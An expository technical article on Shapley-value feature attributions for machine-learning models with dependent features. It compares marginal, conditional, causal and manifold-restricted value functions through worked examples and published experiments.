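# Causal, asymmetric and on-manifold Shapley values for dependent features

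## Shapley values and the problem of missing features

Causal, asymmetric and on-manifold Shapley values are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models whose input features depend on one another. All three modify the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models.

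In machine learning, the proceeds are a single prediction, and the features take the place of the people. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default. A Shapley explanation divides the difference between that score and the average score among the inputs, with one amount for income, another for age, and so on. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a common framework for explanation methods of this kind.

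To split a prediction into Shapley values, we need to know what the model would output if it had only some of the features. A trained model has no such output, so we have to choose how to define it. When features are correlated, different definitions can give very different explanations.

### The Shapley value

In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) introduce Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. A set $S$ of employees is a coalition, and the value function $v$ gives the profit $v(S)$ that they make together. Suppose A alone makes 10, B alone makes 20, and the two together make 50. If A arrives first, A adds 10 and B then adds 40. If B arrives first, B adds 20 and A then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of 20 and B a share of 30.

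With a set $N$ of $n$ players the recipe is the same. Line the players up in every possible order, record how much player $i$ adds on arrival, and take the average:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orderings, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in the ordering $\pi$. Many papers print a second form, which runs over coalitions instead:

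$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that the two are equal. The players before $i$ are exactly those in a given coalition $S$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orderings, because the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three players, $i$ comes first in a third of the orderings, last in a third, and second in a third, which splits into a sixth for each player that could come before it. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^n$ coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so people often sample orderings and average over the sample.

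Four properties single the Shapley value out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.

No other rule satisfies all four. The proof starts with simple games whose value is 1 if every player in some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The null player axiom gives every player outside $T$ a share of zero, and symmetry and efficiency then require an equal split inside $T$. Every game with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines the shares in all of them.

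Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the four properties hold for the value function $v$, which someone builds from the model $f$, rather than for $f$ itself. A feature can be irrelevant to $f$ and still not be a null player in $v$. The theorem gives a unique attribution for each $v$ but doesn't determine which $v$ to use, so it is a weaker reason to trust Shapley explanations than people often assume when they cite it.

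### A rule for missing features

Defining $v$ from $f$ is the hard part. An employee can stay at home, but a model that takes income, age and debt cannot run on income and age alone. The choice is easy for features in the coalition, which keep their actual values from the case being explained, but we must also supply values for the features outside it.

The crudest option is a fixed baseline, such as zero for every feature. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender contributes 0 to his prediction if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model are equivalent.

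It is more common to fill the empty slots with draws from the data and average the outputs. Write $x_S$ for the actual values of the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing features, treated as random. The marginal value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where the missing features come from their joint distribution with no regard to $x_S$. In practice one takes a few hundred rows of background data, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the values of the case at hand, runs the model on every altered row and averages. With no features known this gives the average prediction, and with all of them known it gives $f(x)$, so efficiency makes the shares add up to the difference between the two. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same thing as a baseline drawn at random from the data.

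Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that, for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the marginal share of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. Most people would have written down the same formula without game theory.

In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee first defined $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, in which the missing features are drawn from their distribution given the known ones. Because this is hard to compute, they suggested the marginal version as an approximation, which is exact when the features are independent.

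When features are dependent, overwriting columns produces combinations of values that no real person has. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the marginal rule can combine "marital status = never married" from one person with "relationship = husband" from another. Such a row lies off the data manifold, the region of feature space where real data points lie. The model still returns an output for it, which is included in the average.

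### A worked example

The problem is easiest to see with two features. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be binary and always equal, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each making up half the data. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and we want to explain its output of 1 at $(1,1)$.

With no features known, the average output is 1/2. With only $x_1=1$ known, the marginal rule draws $X_2$ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $v(\{1\})$ is the average of $f(1,0)=0$ and $f(1,1)=1$, which is 1/2. Likewise, $v(\{2\})=1/2$. In either order, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 1/2, so each feature gets 1/4, which seems fair.

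Now change the model at a single input. Let $f(1,0)$ be 5 instead of 0 and leave everything else alone.

| Known features | $v(S)$ with $f(1,0)=0$ | $v(S)$ with $f(1,0)=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The first feature now adds 2.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, for a share of 1.5. The second feature adds 0 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, for a share of −1. The explanation has changed from equal positive shares to a large positive share for the first feature and a negative share for the second, even though the input $(1,0)$ never occurs and every prediction on real data is unchanged.

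If the output at $(1,0)$ is $c$, the shares are $(1+c)/4$ and $(1-c)/4$, so a suitable $c$ can produce any attribution. The training data do not constrain $c$, which depends on how the model extrapolates.

This sensitivity is also the basis of an argument for the marginal rule. When $c=1$, the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which ignores the second feature. The marginal shares are then 1/2 and 0, whereas the conditional rule would give the second feature 1/4. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to defend the marginal rule, because it gives no credit to a feature that the program never reads. On the data, $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ are the same function, so a rule can distinguish them only by using inputs that never occur. Whether it should distinguish them depends on whether the question is about the program or about the world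 that produced the data, and much of the later dispute concerns this choice.

### Observing a value and setting it

The two features in the example agree, but nothing so far explains why. Causal graphs record the why. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, illustrate the basic shapes with everyday cases:

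- In a chain, one thing leads to the next: season → temperature → bike rentals.
- In a fork, one cause has two effects: temperature ← season → hotel occupancy.
- With a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable drives two recorded ones: obesity ← genetic predisposition → sleep apnea.

Each of these shapes produces correlation, which can be used to predict one variable from another whichever shape is behind it. The effect of intervening to change a variable, however, depends on the shape. For example, a cold day is evidence of winter, and so of winter hotel bookings. But if season alone drives bookings, cooling a town by ten degrees in July would not change them.

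Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses the distinction. Here $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X$ turns out to be $x$, while $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=x)]$ is the average of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. On the graph, setting $X$ deletes the arrows that point into it and keeps the arrows that leave it, so the intervention can change the effects of $X$ but not its causes.

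In the example with two binary features, observing $X_1=1$ means that $X_2=1$ for certain, whatever the causal graph. The effect of setting $X_1=1$ depends on the graph. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_2$ also equals 1. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, or a hidden variable causes both, $X_2$ is unaffected and equals 1 only half the time. All three graphs generate the same data, half $(0,0)$ and half $(1,1)$, so no amount of such data is enough to determine which answer is right, and that knowledge has to come from another source.

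Janzing and colleagues write out a case with a hidden common cause. Three features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ share a hidden cause, and all three influence $Y$. Setting the first one gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\;p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

The observational average uses $p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$ in place of $p(x_2,x_3)$. The intervention removes the dependence between $X_1$ and the other two features but keeps the dependence between $X_2$ and $X_3$. The marginal rule performs the same averaging as the intervention, which is why the names are confused throughout the literature.

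### Two meanings of "interventional"

Janzing and colleagues separate a real-world feature, such as a person's actual income, from the model input, the number that sits in the income slot. In the real world income may affect debt. Inside the computer, typing a new number into the income slot does nothing to the debt slot. The inputs cause the output and have no arrows among themselves. If the do-operator applies to inputs, then setting the inputs in $S$ leaves the others at their usual joint distribution, and

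$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

which is the marginal value function, with no causal knowledge about the world required. Hence the name "interventional" for the marginal rule.

Heskes and colleagues use the same notation for their value function, but with a different meaning. They intervene on the real-world features, so setting the season also shifts the temperature, and the result depends on the causal graph. They call theirs "causal" Shapley values because the term "interventional" was already in use.

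Software libraries use "interventional" in the older sense. The tree explainer in SHAP has an "interventional" setting which, according to its documentation, handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", with a citation to Janzing and colleagues. The setting takes a background dataset but no causal graph, so its output does not account for how the features influence one another, although the documentation could suggest that it does. Since version 0.47, the default option selects this setting whenever the user supplies background data, so a user can get it without choosing it. The shapiq library also has an "interventional" mode that takes a reference dataset.

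Papers are also inconsistent about the name. Chen and colleagues wrote the marginal rule as $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(S)]$ in 2020, then chose "marginal" in their 2022 survey to avoid the ambiguity. Sarpong and Commey still list it as "Marginal (interventional)". This use of "marginal" is unrelated to "marginal contribution", the amount a player adds on arrival. A method called interventional is most likely the marginal rule if it uses no causal graph of the real-world features.

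### The two parts that can change

Researchers have proposed fixes to both parts of the ordering formula, the value function $v$ and the weight $1/n!$ on each ordering. The value function can draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, or from their distribution after a do-intervention on the real-world features. The equal weights can be replaced with unequal ones, for instance weights that allow only orderings in which causes come before their effects.

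The contributions along any single ordering add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Efficiency therefore holds for any set of weights on the orderings that sums to one, but unequal weights break symmetry. Heskes and colleagues treat the choice of value function as independent of the choice of weights, so any value function can be used with any weighting.

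## Filling in missing features from the conditional distribution

The conditional value function keeps the known features at their actual values, as the marginal rule does, but draws the missing ones from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

With enough data, we could find every row that matches the case we are explaining on the features in $S$, run the model on those rows unchanged, and average the outputs. This avoids creating contradictory rows, such as one that combines "husband" with "never married". Papers also call this the on-manifold or observational rule.

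Here $v(S)$ is the guess at the model's output that has the smallest average squared error when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose we know a loan applicant's income but not their debt. If people with high incomes tend to have little debt, a high income can lower our guess at the risk score in two ways, through how the model uses income and through what income tells us about debt. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the guess from learning that feature, so income gets some of the credit for debt's effect on the output.

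In the earlier example, where the model multiplies two binary features that always agree, learning either feature reveals the other, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 1. Each feature's share stays at 1/4 regardless of what the model outputs at $(1,0)$.

### Models that agree on all real data

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) works out how much any model can change without changing its predictions on real data. Suppose that $d$ hidden variables generate $n$ features with very little noise, where $d < n$. The data then lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, and every real row satisfies $n-d$ equations of the form $\Psi_k(x)=0$. For example, if one column is the sum of two others, the total minus its parts is always zero.

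We can add any of these expressions to any of the model's $n$ inputs. This changes the formula but not the predictions on real data, where the added term is zero. Frye and colleagues count an $n(n-d)$-dimensional family of models that behave identically on the data. These models all have the same conditional Shapley values, because the conditional rule evaluates the model only on the data. Their marginal values can differ, because splicing rows together produces inputs that break the equations. A developer can use this freedom to remove a person's sex from a model's inputs while keeping its predictions, and Frye and colleagues trained a census-income model that came close to doing so.

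For a very good classifier, the conditional values depend even less on the model. Let $f_y(x)$ be the predicted probability of class $y$, and suppose that it equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. Then

$$v(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S)$$

The formula no longer depends on the model. It is now the probability an ideal forecaster would assign to $y$ after seeing only $x_S$, so each feature gets credit for the predictive information it carries. Real models approach this limit when they have plenty of data and enough capacity to fit it.

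### The experimental case for the conditional rule

To compare the two rules against a known answer, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of one hidden binary variable, so all 20 lie near 0 or all 20 lie near 1. In the other 1%, the first five features lie near the opposite value from the other 15. They repeated this at eight noise levels, and each time an isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly.

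Such a point is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest Shapley values. They knew the distributions that generated the data, so they could sample from them directly for both rules. The marginal explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

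The errors come from splicing together features from different rows. Suppose the coalition contains features 6 to 10 of an outlier, all near 0. The marginal rule fills in the other fifteen features from a random row, and about half the time those values are all near 1. The spliced point then has five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, so it looks like an outlier even though the five known features are ordinary. Frye and colleagues found that the forest's outputs on spliced points were distributed very differently from its outputs on real points.

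The forest does produce those outputs, so the marginal rule's explanation describes it correctly. But someone who asks why a detector flagged a transaction probably doesn't want an answer that depends on how the detector treats transactions that cannot happen. An outlier detector is also an unusually hard case for the marginal rule, because it is designed to detect points that break the usual correlations, and splicing creates such points.

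Three further experiments use global Shapley values, which summarise a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For each labelled case, Frye and colleagues explain the probability that the model gives to the correct label, then average each feature's share over all cases. The global values add up to the model's accuracy minus the part due to class balance alone. Accuracy here means the success rate when labels are picked at random according to the model's probabilities. If the method works, a feature's global value is the portion of the accuracy due to that feature.

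Frye and colleagues used ten yes/no features from survey data on drug use, such as whether a person had taken mushrooms or ecstasy, to predict whether the person had ever taken LSD. Their random forest was 82.2% accurate on data with a 57:43 class split. With only ten binary features, they could find real rows that matched any coalition, so they sampled the conditional distribution directly from the data.

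They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, $2^{10}=1{,}024$ models, and used each model's accuracy as the value of its coalition. The Shapley values of this second game measure the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature to the inputs. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

This is what the formula for an ideal classifier predicts, since a good model trained only on $x_S$ approximates $p(y\mid x_S)$. It therefore checks the theory on a real model, but it doesn't settle which rule is right. In practice, conditional values can be used to estimate how useful each feature is as a source of information without training a thousand models.

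Global values can be negative under the marginal rule. Frye and colleagues show this with a small synthetic dataset that has a label for death and two binary features, which can be thought of as disease severity and treatment intensity. Intensive treatment is associated with a higher death rate overall, because sicker patients receive it, but it slightly lowers the death rate among patients who are equally ill. Treatment gets a negative global value under the marginal rule and a positive one under the conditional rule.

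Some made-up numbers show where the signs come from. Let half the patients be severely ill, and let 80% of them receive intensive treatment, against 20% of the others. Let the predicted risk of death be 0.2, plus 0.7 for severe illness, minus 0.1 for intensive treatment. The average risk is 0.5, and a severely ill patient on intensive treatment has a risk of 0.8. The shares for this patient are:

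| Rule | Severe illness | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Conditional | +0.23 | +0.07 |

Under the conditional rule, treatment raises the predicted risk because it is a sign of severe illness. Over all patients, its global value is −0.016 with the marginal rule and 0.027 with the conditional rule, the same signs that Frye and colleagues report. The negative value makes little sense as a share of accuracy, since knowing a patient's treatment helps predict the outcome. But a doctor who took the +0.07 as the effect of treatment would conclude that treatment increases the risk of death. The marginal rule gives the right sign for how treatment changes the prediction at a given severity.

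The same thing happens in a real dataset of abalone, a type of shellfish. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone was older or younger than the median age, with 78% accuracy, from eight features including four weights and three lengths. The weights and lengths are tightly correlated, so most splices describe animals that couldn't exist. One feature received a large negative global value under the marginal rule, while the conditional values stayed positive.

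In a test on handwritten digits, the marginal rule filled in missing pixels from other digits, which produced pictures that no longer looked like digits. The network made informative predictions on these pictures only when the coalition contained most of the pixels. With the conditional rule, the network needed far fewer pixels, and the explanations clearly showed the digit's strokes.

### Credit for a feature that the model never reads

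The case against the conditional rule starts with the example that Janzing and colleagues use, in which the binary feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The average output is 1/2. Someone who learns $x_2$ can infer $x_1$, so

$$v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12,\qquad v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=x_1$$

When the second feature comes first, it adds $x_1-\frac12$, and when it comes last it adds nothing. Its share is therefore

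$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\frac{x_1}{2}-\frac14$$

This is 1/4 when the features equal 1 and −1/4 when they equal 0. Either way, the second feature gets half of the total, although the program never uses it. Under the marginal rule, that feature gets zero.

Janzing and colleagues trace the problem to confusing real-world features with model inputs. Setting input 1 to a value does not change input 2, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, as they do under the marginal rule. If we only observe that input 1 has that value, however, we learn something about the real feature behind it, and therefore about input 2. The change in the expected output then mixes the influences of both inputs, so in their view the conditional rule does not measure the causal effect of an input.

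They also ran experiments with linear models. In one, they picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings (561 features, 10,299 rows), trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with the "true" contribution. They did this 1,000 times and found smaller errors for the marginal rule. But the contribution they treat as true is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test was almost certain to favor the marginal rule. Frye and colleagues' retraining check has the opposite bias, because its benchmark is close to the conditional value by construction.

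Sundararajan and Najmi show that a feature's conditional share can also fall when an increase in that feature raises the output. Let $f=100x+y$, and let the data contain three equally common cases: $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x=1$ increases the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional share of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$ in these data, so a zero in $y$ is strong evidence for a high output. Someone who read the shares as a description of $f$ would wrongly think that raising $y$ lowers the output.

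They also found that unused features received credit in practice. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression on three quarters of a dataset of 442 patients. The model kept three of ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement) and gave the other seven a coefficient of zero, but the conditional rule still assigned non-zero values to the unused features. Some of this may be estimation error rather than an effect of the rule, since they matched patients on continuous measurements and few patients in a small dataset match exactly. Still, the copy example shows that better estimates would not remove the problem.

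Linearity, which Sundararajan and Najmi list as another failure, fails only for some choices of players. A conditional expectation is linear in $f$, so if every feature is a player in every game, each feature's share for a sum of two models is the sum of its shares for the two models. In their example, each model's game includes only the features that model uses, and the shares no longer add up. This can matter for tree ensembles, where different trees use different features. Sundararajan and Najmi saw large discrepancies with an ensemble of two shallow trees.

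### Why no rule can satisfy both sides

No rule can ignore impossible inputs, give zero to unused features, and still have its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. In the copy example, the models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ agree on every real case, so a rule that ignores impossible inputs has to explain both in the same way. The first model doesn't use $x_2$ and the second doesn't use $x_1$, so that shared explanation would have to give zero to both features. The shares would then add up to 0, but the prediction at $(1,1)$ exceeds the average by 1/2.

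So a method can't guarantee all three of these properties: the same explanation for models that agree on the data, zero credit for unused features, and efficiency. The marginal rule gives up the first, and the conditional rule gives up the second. Which property to give up depends on what the explanation is for.

In 2020, Chen and colleagues framed this argument as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The marginal rule measures how much each input moved this model's output, while the conditional rule measures how much each fact about the case helps someone predict that output. They tested the rules on two tasks, one for each kind of explanation.

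For the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one after another, up to ten features, to see how quickly the predicted odds of default fell. The odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This makes sense, since the conditional ranking can give credit to features that the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect on the output. The experiment also tests the effect of changing the model's inputs directly, which is what the marginal rule measures. It leaves out the way several features may change at once when a real applicant takes a better-paid job.

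The second task was to find genes that influence how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. A dropped gene may still be one of the 40. The conditional ranking spreads credit to such genes, and it recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

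An Elastic Net, another form of linear regression, spreads its coefficients over correlated features during training. Its marginal ranking did about as well as the Lasso's conditional ranking. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. At least for linear models, then, someone interested in the data can choose a model that does this and explain it with the marginal rule.

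Another awkward property of the conditional rule is that it can credit features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, but not to the model, it received credit and the other features received less. The explanation therefore depends on which unused features someone includes. Chen and colleagues think this can help detect bias, because it can reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

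Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, does not accept that each rule has its place. He starts with a linear model of two standardised features with correlation $\rho$ and coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If the features are normally distributed, the conditional share of the first one is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right)$$

The first term is the marginal share, and the second moves credit between the features. If the model does not use $x_1$ ($\beta_1=0$), that feature still gets a share of $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. With $\beta_1=2$, $\beta_2=3$ and both features equal to 1, the shares are $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

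Rozenfeld then writes the conditional Shapley value of $X_1$ as the average of two causal attributions. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, a causal method can give $X_1$ the whole amount $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$, which includes its influence through $X_2$. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, it gives $X_1$ only $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})$. He concludes that the conditional rule treats every correlation as causation in both directions at once, and he calls it fundamentally flawed. He regards the marginal rule's trouble with unrealistic inputs as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which people can often at least partly fix.

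The algebra is correct, but with two features it only restates the definition, since a Shapley value always averages over the two orders. The objection works against anyone who reads conditional values as causal effects, but much less against Frye and colleagues, who interpret them as predictive information. We learn something about severity from seeing that a patient receives intensive treatment, even though we can't learn from either rule what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment.

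The dispute is still open. The SHAP package applies the marginal rule to tree models whenever a user supplies background data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes conditional values as the standard and sets marginal ones aside. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values in R and Python, warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favors the conditional rule, arguing that the marginal one puts too much weight on a model's algebraic form. Sarpong and Commey list both rules and ask authors to report which one they used. This seems a minimum requirement, since the two can give very different answers.

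### Compromises between the two rules

Several researchers have looked for a value function that stays close to the marginal rule but does not depend on unrealistic inputs. One motive is security. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can take a model that relies only on a sensitive feature, such as race, and change its outputs on inputs unlike the data so that the marginal rule gives that feature no credit.

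#### ManifoldShap

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes to splice rows as the marginal rule does and then discard the unrealistic ones. The user chooses a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of feature space that contains the case to be explained, and the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal{Z}\big]$$

If the do-intervention acts on model inputs, as it does for Janzing and colleagues, this equals

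$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal{Z}\}\big]}{P\big((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal{Z}\big)}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, so the fraction is the average output over the splices that fall inside the region. The region can be all points whose probability density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, or the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99%. In practice, one trains a classifier to recognise unrealistic rows.

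Under ManifoldShap, if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, then $v(S)$ differs by at most $\delta$ for every coalition, however much the models differ outside $\mathcal{Z}$. The conditional rule does not guarantee this when some real data lie outside $\mathcal{Z}$, even if only 1% do, because a large enough change to the model on that 1% can change the conditional averages by any amount. This is consistent with the result of Frye and colleagues, which is about models that agree on all the data.

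ManifoldShap's explanation depends on the region $\mathcal{Z}$. A low density threshold keeps almost every spliced input, so the values approach the marginal ones and become easier to manipulate. A high threshold discards more spliced inputs, so the values reflect less of how the program responds to its inputs. The values also add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output inside $\mathcal{Z}$, which may not be the overall average. In the paper's experiments, ManifoldShap was much less sensitive to correlation than the conditional rule, but the region can be narrow enough to remove this advantage, as happens when features are exact copies of each other.

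#### Joint baseline Shapley

Instead of discarding unlikely inputs, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, give them less weight. They fill the missing features from a fixed baseline $x'$ and multiply the model's output by the probability density of the resulting input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

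An impossible combination of feature values has zero density, so it contributes nothing. Yeh and colleagues show that this is the only formula that satisfies a set of axioms about respecting both the model and the data.

They also argue that someone can manipulate conditional values through rare inputs. The conditional rule weights a completed row by $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$, which is the row's density divided by the density of its known features. If the known features are themselves a rare combination, this weight can be large even though the row hardly ever occurs. Changing the model in a low-density region can then change $v(S)$ a lot. The joint baseline formula has no such division, so a change in $f$ counts only in proportion to the density at that point.

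The drawback is that the formula explains $f(x)p(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. The shares add up to the difference in this product between the case and the baseline, which is hard to interpret if we wanted to know why someone's risk score is high. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a striking counterexample for the version that averages over random baselines. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Then

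$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

Feature 1 is the only feature the model uses, but the density cancels it, so it gets zero for every input and feature 2 gets all the credit. The two features are independent, so the marginal and conditional rules give the same result, and neither has this problem.

The method also needs an estimate of the density at every spliced point, whereas ManifoldShap depends only on which side of a boundary the point is on. According to the same paper, this makes ManifoldShap considerably more robust to errors in the density estimate.

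#### Cohort Shapley

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, avoid constructing inputs because doing so can produce impossible combinations, such as a systolic blood pressure lower than the diastolic or a graduation date before the date of birth. For each feature, they define which people in the data count as similar to the target person. This can mean having the same answer on a yes/no feature, or a value within a distance $\delta$ chosen by a subject expert on a continuous one.

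A coalition $S$ then picks out a cohort $C_S$, the people who are similar to the target on every feature in $S$. Its value is the cohort's average prediction minus the average over everyone:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S}f(x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of people in the data. With no features known, the cohort is the whole dataset, and each new feature removes the people who don't match the target person on it. The target person always matches, so no cohort is empty. The calculation needs only the predictions the model has already made, so an auditor who can't run the model can still do it.

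Cohort Shapley is a version of the conditional rule. If "similar" means "identical", it is the conditional rule applied to the rows of the dataset. The distance $\delta$ is needed because continuous values rarely match exactly. Cohort Shapley drops the requirement that features the model does not use get zero credit. Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage when checking whether a lender discriminates through other variables, since a protected attribute can get credit even if it was missing from the training data. They also point out that two identical variables with the same definition of similarity receive equal shares, whereas their marginal shares depend on which of the two the training algorithm used.

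The results also depend on $\delta$, and a cohort that matches on many features may contain few people, which can make its average unreliable. If the final cohort includes people other than the target, the shares explain the cohort's average prediction, which may differ from the target's prediction.

#### The copy example under each rule

The table compares all of these methods on the model $f=x_1$. It shows the share that each method assigns to the unused feature $x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, first when $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and then when the two agree 90% of the time. In the second case, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each make up 45% of the data, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ each make up 5%.

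| Value function | Exact copy | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, or cohort Shapley with exact matching | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap, $\mathcal{Z}$ contains all four combinations | 0 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint baseline, $x'=(0,0)$ | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Every method that ignores the impossible combinations gives the exact copy half of the credit. With 90% agreement, ManifoldShap gives $x_2$ nothing if the threshold includes the combinations with 5% probability, and 0.25 if it excludes them. A small change in the threshold can therefore move the credit for $x_2$ from zero to more than the conditional rule gives. The joint baseline row looks like the conditional one, but its entries are in units of output times probability, and with 90% agreement the two shares add up to 0.45 instead of 0.5.

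## Estimating conditional expectations from data

The conditional rule requires distributions that we have to estimate. With $n$ features there are $2^n-2$ coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and each has its own conditional distribution for the missing features. Ten features give 1,022 distributions, and twenty give more than a million.

Each distribution also changes with the values of the known features, and many combinations of values are rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows and ten independent features, each with five equally common values. About 80 rows will match a given case on three features, but we should expect an average of only 0.64 rows to match on six. If the features are continuous, an exact match is unlikely even on one feature.

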